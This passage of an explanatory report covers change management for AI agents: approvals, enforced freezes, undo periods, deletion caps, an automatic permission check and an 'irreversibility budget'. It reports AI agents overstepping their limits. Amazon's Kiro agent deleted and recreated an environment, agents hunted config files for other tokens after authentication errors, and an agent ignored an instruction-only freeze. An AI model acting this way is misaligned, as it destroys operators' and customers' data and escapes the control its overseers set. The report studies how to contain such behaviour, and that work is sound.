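
Their argument about alerts is sound even without such a test, because closing an alert doesn't change an agent's permissions. It is less certain that the record would lead to a fix. Somebody first has to discover the exposure, which Salomon and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when agents find credentials on their own. Crane couldn't have recorded the danger of the PocketOS token while he believed it could only manage domains. An owner can also keep accepting a known risk at every review.

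## Change management: approvals, freezes, staged releases and undo

A log shows a deletion only after the data is gone, so companies also try to catch bad changes before they reach a live system, and to keep any that get through small and reversible. Change management covers the approvals, freezes, staged releases and rollback plans they use to do this.

### How a change reaches a live system

Suppose an engineer at the shop wants the cleanup job to delete sessions after 12 hours instead of a day. In a company with a full process, the change goes through six steps:

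1. The engineer writes down what she wants to change, why, and how to reverse it.
2. A colleague reads the new code and looks for mistakes.
3. Whoever is responsible for the database approves the change and sets a time for it.
4. The new script first runs on a small part of the data, such as the sessions of 1% of customers.
5. The engineers watch for signs of trouble, such as a jump in logins.
6. If they see trouble, they put the old script back and restore what they can. Otherwise they extend the change to all customers.

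The nightly cleanup skips all of this. Nobody approves each 2 a.m. run, because a colleague reviewed the script when it was new and it hasn't changed since. That exemption is reasonable as long as reviewing the script once amounts to reviewing every run, which isn't always true even for scripts. When Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites, it was running an existing script on a new list of targets.

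An agent may write different commands on each run, so the organization can't review them in advance, though it can review the agent's instructions, tools and account. If the agent inherits the script's exemption from approval along with its account, its commands reach the live database without anyone reading them first.

The shop could ask the agent to write a script and then put that script through the six steps. This works well for a job that repeats, but badly for a fault in the middle of the night, when the agent has to try something, look at the result and decide what to do next. For that kind of work, the shop has to approve actions as they come up or limit the harm an unapproved action can do.

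### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally, had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the date only as mid-December.

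According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. Two people normally have to sign off before Kiro can push a change. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains that in this case the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected.

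Amazon published a rebuttal on about 20 February, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a misconfigured role caused it, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer asked about the interruption. The company had since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". It also called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

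The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times had included Amazon's explanation about permissions in its original story. The dispute is mostly over whether the cause was the role's broad permissions or the agent's choice to delete the environment. If the role was the cause, Amazon should look for other roles that are too broad, since a careless engineer could have done the same damage. If the agent's choice was the cause, correcting one role leaves the agent just as likely to delete the next thing it's allowed to.

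Amazon is right that the role would have let any tool delete the environment, but not every tool was equally likely to do so. As The Verge points out, few engineers would scrap a working environment to make a change. Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security executive, later said that agents may do this with no attacker involved. In an interview with The Register, quoted in Hembree (2026), *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, he said that an agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. He recommended explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage. This fits the rebuilt incidents, where warnings worked best when they included the consequence. Brandwine did not connect his remark with Kiro, but it makes Amazon's description of AI's involvement as a "coincidence" harder to accept.

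The remedy doesn't settle the question either, because Amazon doesn't specify what peer review for production access covers. A second engineer could approve who receives access, which is a check on permissions, or what someone does with that access, which would have required a person to review Kiro's plan.

The two sign-offs Kiro usually needed apparently didn't apply once it was working with the operator's permissions. The same would happen at the shop if its rules required an engineer to approve each deletion but the cleanup account could delete without that approval. An agent using the account could skip the approval without having been told about the rule.

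### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

A similar argument broke out three weeks later over Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. In early March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four serious incidents in a week.

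The Financial Times obtained a briefing for an internal Amazon meeting about the outages. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to changes made with the help of generative AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites the newspaper's report that, as a result, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also cites the Financial Times and adds that someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, wrote to staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

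In its second rebuttal, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The disagreement may be partly about wording. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that rule covers all changes, Amazon could have tightened its approvals and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI users. The public evidence doesn't show whether a separate rule for AI-assisted code ever took effect.

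Even if Amazon's account is entirely correct, it shows that human approval can fail. The AI tool only gave advice and a person decided whether to act on it, which is the arrangement approval rules are meant to create, but the person still acted on bad advice. A senior engineer would have caught the error only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also concedes that its systems let one team's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have". A staged release or a limit on the size of a change would address that problem without depending on anyone to spot the error.

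### Where the 93% figure comes from

Coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Parkinson and colleagues write that users of one vendor's agent approved 93% of its prompts, a figure often cited in discussions of approval. They present it as a sign that people approve broad increases in authority to get on with their work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. It gives no sample size, time period or method. The post introduces auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check, so Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective.

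An approval rate can't show fatigue by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are dangerous. A perfectly careful user approves 98% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A rate of 93% could therefore come from a very careful user, and we can't tell without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal. The rate also excludes users who no longer see the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

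That later post reports a 97% approval rate and describes a much better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the check let through.

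Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous command, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

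The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. An engineer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, so the true rate for the shop's engineers could be well above 13.6%. But it would have to be several times higher for a prompt to be a strong barrier.

### Why people approve harmful commands

Users often can't tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. A prompt to run "make test" in the rebuilt Replit case would also have been uninformative.

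*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. It warns against tools that learn from those approvals and approve similar requests in future. It also proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. For the cleanup agent, "delete 41,000 rows from sessions, recoverable for 48 hours" would be easier to judge than a line of database code.

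Brandwine argues that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agents that are worth less if a person has to approve each step.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting works when an agent spends an hour on a wrong approach, but it would not have helped with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

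### Fewer and better approvals

People appear to pay more attention when an agent asks less often and about something larger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% figure suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch, because some rejections surely concern style or approach rather than danger.

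*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. However, an agent may depart from the approved plan when something fails. For example, if an engineer approves "remove expired sessions" and the deletion times out, the agent might drop the table. Approving a plan is useful only if something checks that later commands stay within it.

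A company can also require approval only for actions that change something. Read-only actions can't delete data, though they can still expose it. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) reports that the Kiro team at AWS uses an agent to diagnose alarms on its live service, and that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. If the shop's diagnosis agent had a similar share of read-only calls and made 1,000 calls in a week, an engineer would have to judge about 31 requests instead of 1,000.

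Anthropic's auto mode automates the first decision on whether an agent may act. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without further checks. For most other actions, a separate model judges whether the user authorised the action, based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic lists the kinds of behaviour the model should block, with examples from its own incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

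In the March tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite shared history.

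Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes most sense when reviewers get a few important requests a week, each with its effect written out, and much less sense when they get a prompt every few minutes.

### Freezes that the system enforces

A freeze is a period when changes are forbidden, such as the week before Christmas at an online shop. The freeze on Replit's agent was only an instruction and did not change the agent's permissions.

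To enforce a freeze, the shop has to change what its systems accept. It could make the pipeline's deploy account read-only, or withdraw the agent's database write permission until a set date. The agent would then get an error whether it had forgotten the freeze, misread it or not realized that running the tests would change something. Whoever lifts the freeze has to use a credential that the agent can't reach.

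A control that blocks only some changes is easy to mistake for a freeze. The hosting company Railway announced an on/off control for automatic deployment in its changelog of 1 May 2026 (Railway, 2026). Turning it off should keep newly pushed code from going live automatically, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a database through the API. Administrators on Railway can also mark an environment as restricted. Other team members then can't see its settings or logs, but, as Abdelwahab explains, they can still trigger a deployment by pushing code.

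Scheduled jobs complicate a freeze. If the shop makes the whole database read-only, the cleanup fails and nobody can place an order. If it exempts the cleanup job, an agent that can edit the job's script or settings can still change live data, so the shop would have to freeze the script and its settings too.

### Railway's 48-hour undo

Approvals and freezes are meant to block actions before they happen. Some harmful actions will still get through, so an undo period, such as the one a soft delete provides, delays their permanent effect.

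On 13 April 2026, 11 days before an agent caused the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked whether a database volume deleted through the API could be recovered. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the API and wrote that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data in one step. According to Abdelwahab, it also began to delay deleting backups, which had seemed to vanish along with the PocketOS volume. The dashboard already listed changes for users to review before deploying or discarding them, and Railway's own agent stages destructive operations in the same way.

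Unlike approval, the undo period works even if nobody recognises the bad command beforehand. It works the same whether the command came from an agent, a script or a tired engineer. It would also have worked with the overly broad token that the agent found, provided the token couldn't be used to shorten the 48 hours.

But somebody has to notice the loss in time. PocketOS's customers felt the effects within a day, so 48 hours would have been enough. It won't be enough if an agent deletes an archive that the accountants open once a quarter. The undo period also covers only deletions of whole volumes. If an agent logs in to the database and deletes every row, the volume stays in place and Railway has nothing to undo. And a company still has an outage until it restores the data.

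### Limits that hold without anyone watching

Several other limits work without a person's attention. Each of them fails if the agent's own credential can remove it.

| Limit | What it does | How an agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Keeps deleted data for a set time | By ending the period early, or overwriting data instead of deleting it |
| Backups under a separate account | Keep a copy that the live account can't delete | By finding a credential for the backup account |
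| Deletion protection | Makes the platform refuse a deletion until someone switches the protection off | By switching it off, if its account may do so |
| A cap on the size of a change | Refuses a change that affects too many items at once | By splitting the change into smaller ones, unless the cap covers a whole day |

A daily cap on deletions could have prevented most of Atlassian's loss in 2022. The first live run had correctly covered 30 sites. If the system had required further approval to delete more than 50 sites in a day, the faulty run would have stopped at 50 instead of deleting 883. The cap would have worked even though every deletion looked normal in the monitoring software.

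Caps suit agents well because they don't depend on what the agent intends or how it phrases a command. The right number is hard to choose. A cap just above the usual amount produces false alarms in busy weeks, and engineers may raise it until it no longer stops anything. A cap also doesn't protect a single critical item, such as the only orders table.

### Payments, disclosures and other permanent effects

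Undo periods and backups help only if the system can reverse the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them. The examples here come from the shop.

| Class | What reversal takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Counting the rows in the sessions table |
| Reversible | An exact undo | Restoring a soft-deleted row |
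| Compensable | A further action, at some cost | Refunding a customer whom the agent charged twice |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Posting customers' addresses on a public page |

A refund returns the money but not the customer's overdraft fee or the time spent on the phone. If the shop pays the wrong supplier, it depends on that supplier to send the money back. Disclosure is harder to undo, because the shop can take the page down but can't make strangers forget what they read or delete their copies. An email to the wrong person has the same problem.

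A more capable model would choose fewer of these actions by mistake, but the ones it did choose would be just as hard to reverse. A change to the system can sometimes make an action easier to reverse. Railway made volume deletion reversible by adding a delay, and the shop could do the same for outgoing payments by holding them for an hour. Nobody can reverse a disclosure once it has happened, so the shop can only delay the posting or refuse it.

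### The Irreversibility Budget

Many small permitted actions can also add up to a large permanent loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a running account of such losses. A company sets a limit for a given period, and software outside the agents charges each action against it:

**Allow the action only if: charges so far + charge for this action ≤ budget**

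The charge for an action is the loss that would remain after refunds, backups and other recovery. It is almost nothing for a cancelled draft order and large for a signed long-term contract. The agents can't understate the charges because they don't set them. Any action the software doesn't recognise gets the highest charge that might apply.

The elastic scheme of Parkinson and colleagues charges for every minute that an agent holds a permission, so a nine-second deletion incurs only a small charge. Under the Irreversibility Budget, the charge depends instead on what the deletion destroys.

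Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation. Fifty agents buy supplies for a company, each with a limit of $50,000 per purchase. The company can tolerate a permanent loss of $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's prices jump, buying immediately seems sensible to every agent. The company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but sometimes much less, so a cautious 52% of each purchase's price counts against the budget.

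With only the individual limits, every purchase was within the rules, but the total loss exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs. It averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times that amount, and with 1,000 agents it reached 48 times that amount. The budget kept the loss below $250,000 in every run, at about $120,000 on average. Each purchase is charged to the budget at 52% of its price, so $250,000 allows about $480,000 of purchases, and a quarter of that is lost.

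An emergency stop did less well because, unlike a charge in advance, it can let losses exceed the limit. It halted the agents once the observed loss reached $250,000, but the final loss was slightly above the limit when each loss was reported immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when reports arrived late.

The budget also blocked useful work. Only 14% of the purchases during the price jump went ahead, and later purchases had to wait until the budget renewed. A company could have a person approve exceptions. That would bring back the weaknesses of approval, but for far fewer decisions.

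The charges are the weakest part. When the simulation set them at half their proper level, the loss exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the price jump also made purchases harder to reverse, so that the company recovered only 25% instead of 75%, the loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say the main open problem is setting cautious charges that allow for such shared causes. They also doubt that a single scale can cover both money and exposed data. The proposal has not been tried in a real company, and for most old systems somebody would first have to work out how much loss each action could cause.

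### A gate and an undo period for the cleanup account

The shop can build simpler versions of these controls into its database. Suppose the agent takes over the cleanup and the monthly import and gets its own account. The account can't delete rows or drop tables directly, but it can call two procedures that the agent can't edit.

The first procedure marks old session rows as deleted, and the login software ignores the marked rows. After 48 hours, a separate job permanently removes them, using an account that the agent can't use. The shop gains about 40,000 sessions a day, so a normal night's cleanup covers about that many rows. The procedure can't mark more than 50,000 rows in a day without an engineer's approval.

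In the earlier mistake, an edit turned 24 hours into 24 seconds. Just before the cleanup, the table holds two days of sessions, or about 80,000 rows. The faulty run would try to mark nearly all of them, hit the cap and stop. Since old sessions can wait, the request stays in a queue until morning, when an engineer can review it while alert. A smaller mistake, such as a limit of 20 hours instead of 24, would pass under the cap and log out some customers early, but their sessions could be restored during the undo period.

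The second procedure replaces a table for the monthly import. It renames the old table and keeps it for 48 hours instead of dropping it. The procedure runs only after an engineer approves a request that shows the table's name, its number of rows and when a program last used it. The engineer gets about one such request a month. Requiring approval for every nightly cleanup would produce 30 a month, nearly all of them harmless, and the engineer would learn to approve them without reading them.

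The expected-loss sum roughly estimates how much each control contributes. It again assumes 0.2 attempts a month to drop a wrong table, at $100,000 each, and it also assumes 95% recovery. The shares for the person and the automatic check come from Anthropic's study.

| Control | Calculation | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × $100,000 | $20,000 |
| A person who stops 13.6% of attempts | $20,000 × 0.864 | $17,280 |
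| An undo period that recovers 95% | $20,000 × 0.05 | $1,000 |
| The person and the undo period | $17,280 × 0.05 | $864 |
| An automatic check that stops 89%, and the undo period | $20,000 × 0.11 × 0.05 | $110 |

An engineer who sees one clear request a month should do better than testers who saw dozens of routine ones. If she stopped half of the attempts, the loss with the undo period would be $500. Even then, most of the reduction would come from the undo period, which also takes less of her time.

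The order reverses for harm that the shop can't undo. If the agent is emailing customers about their subscriptions and attaches the wrong customer's records, almost none of the loss can be recovered, and only a barrier before sending can reduce it. The shop therefore has good reason to let the nightly cleanup run without approval and have its engineers focus on outgoing messages, payments and published files.
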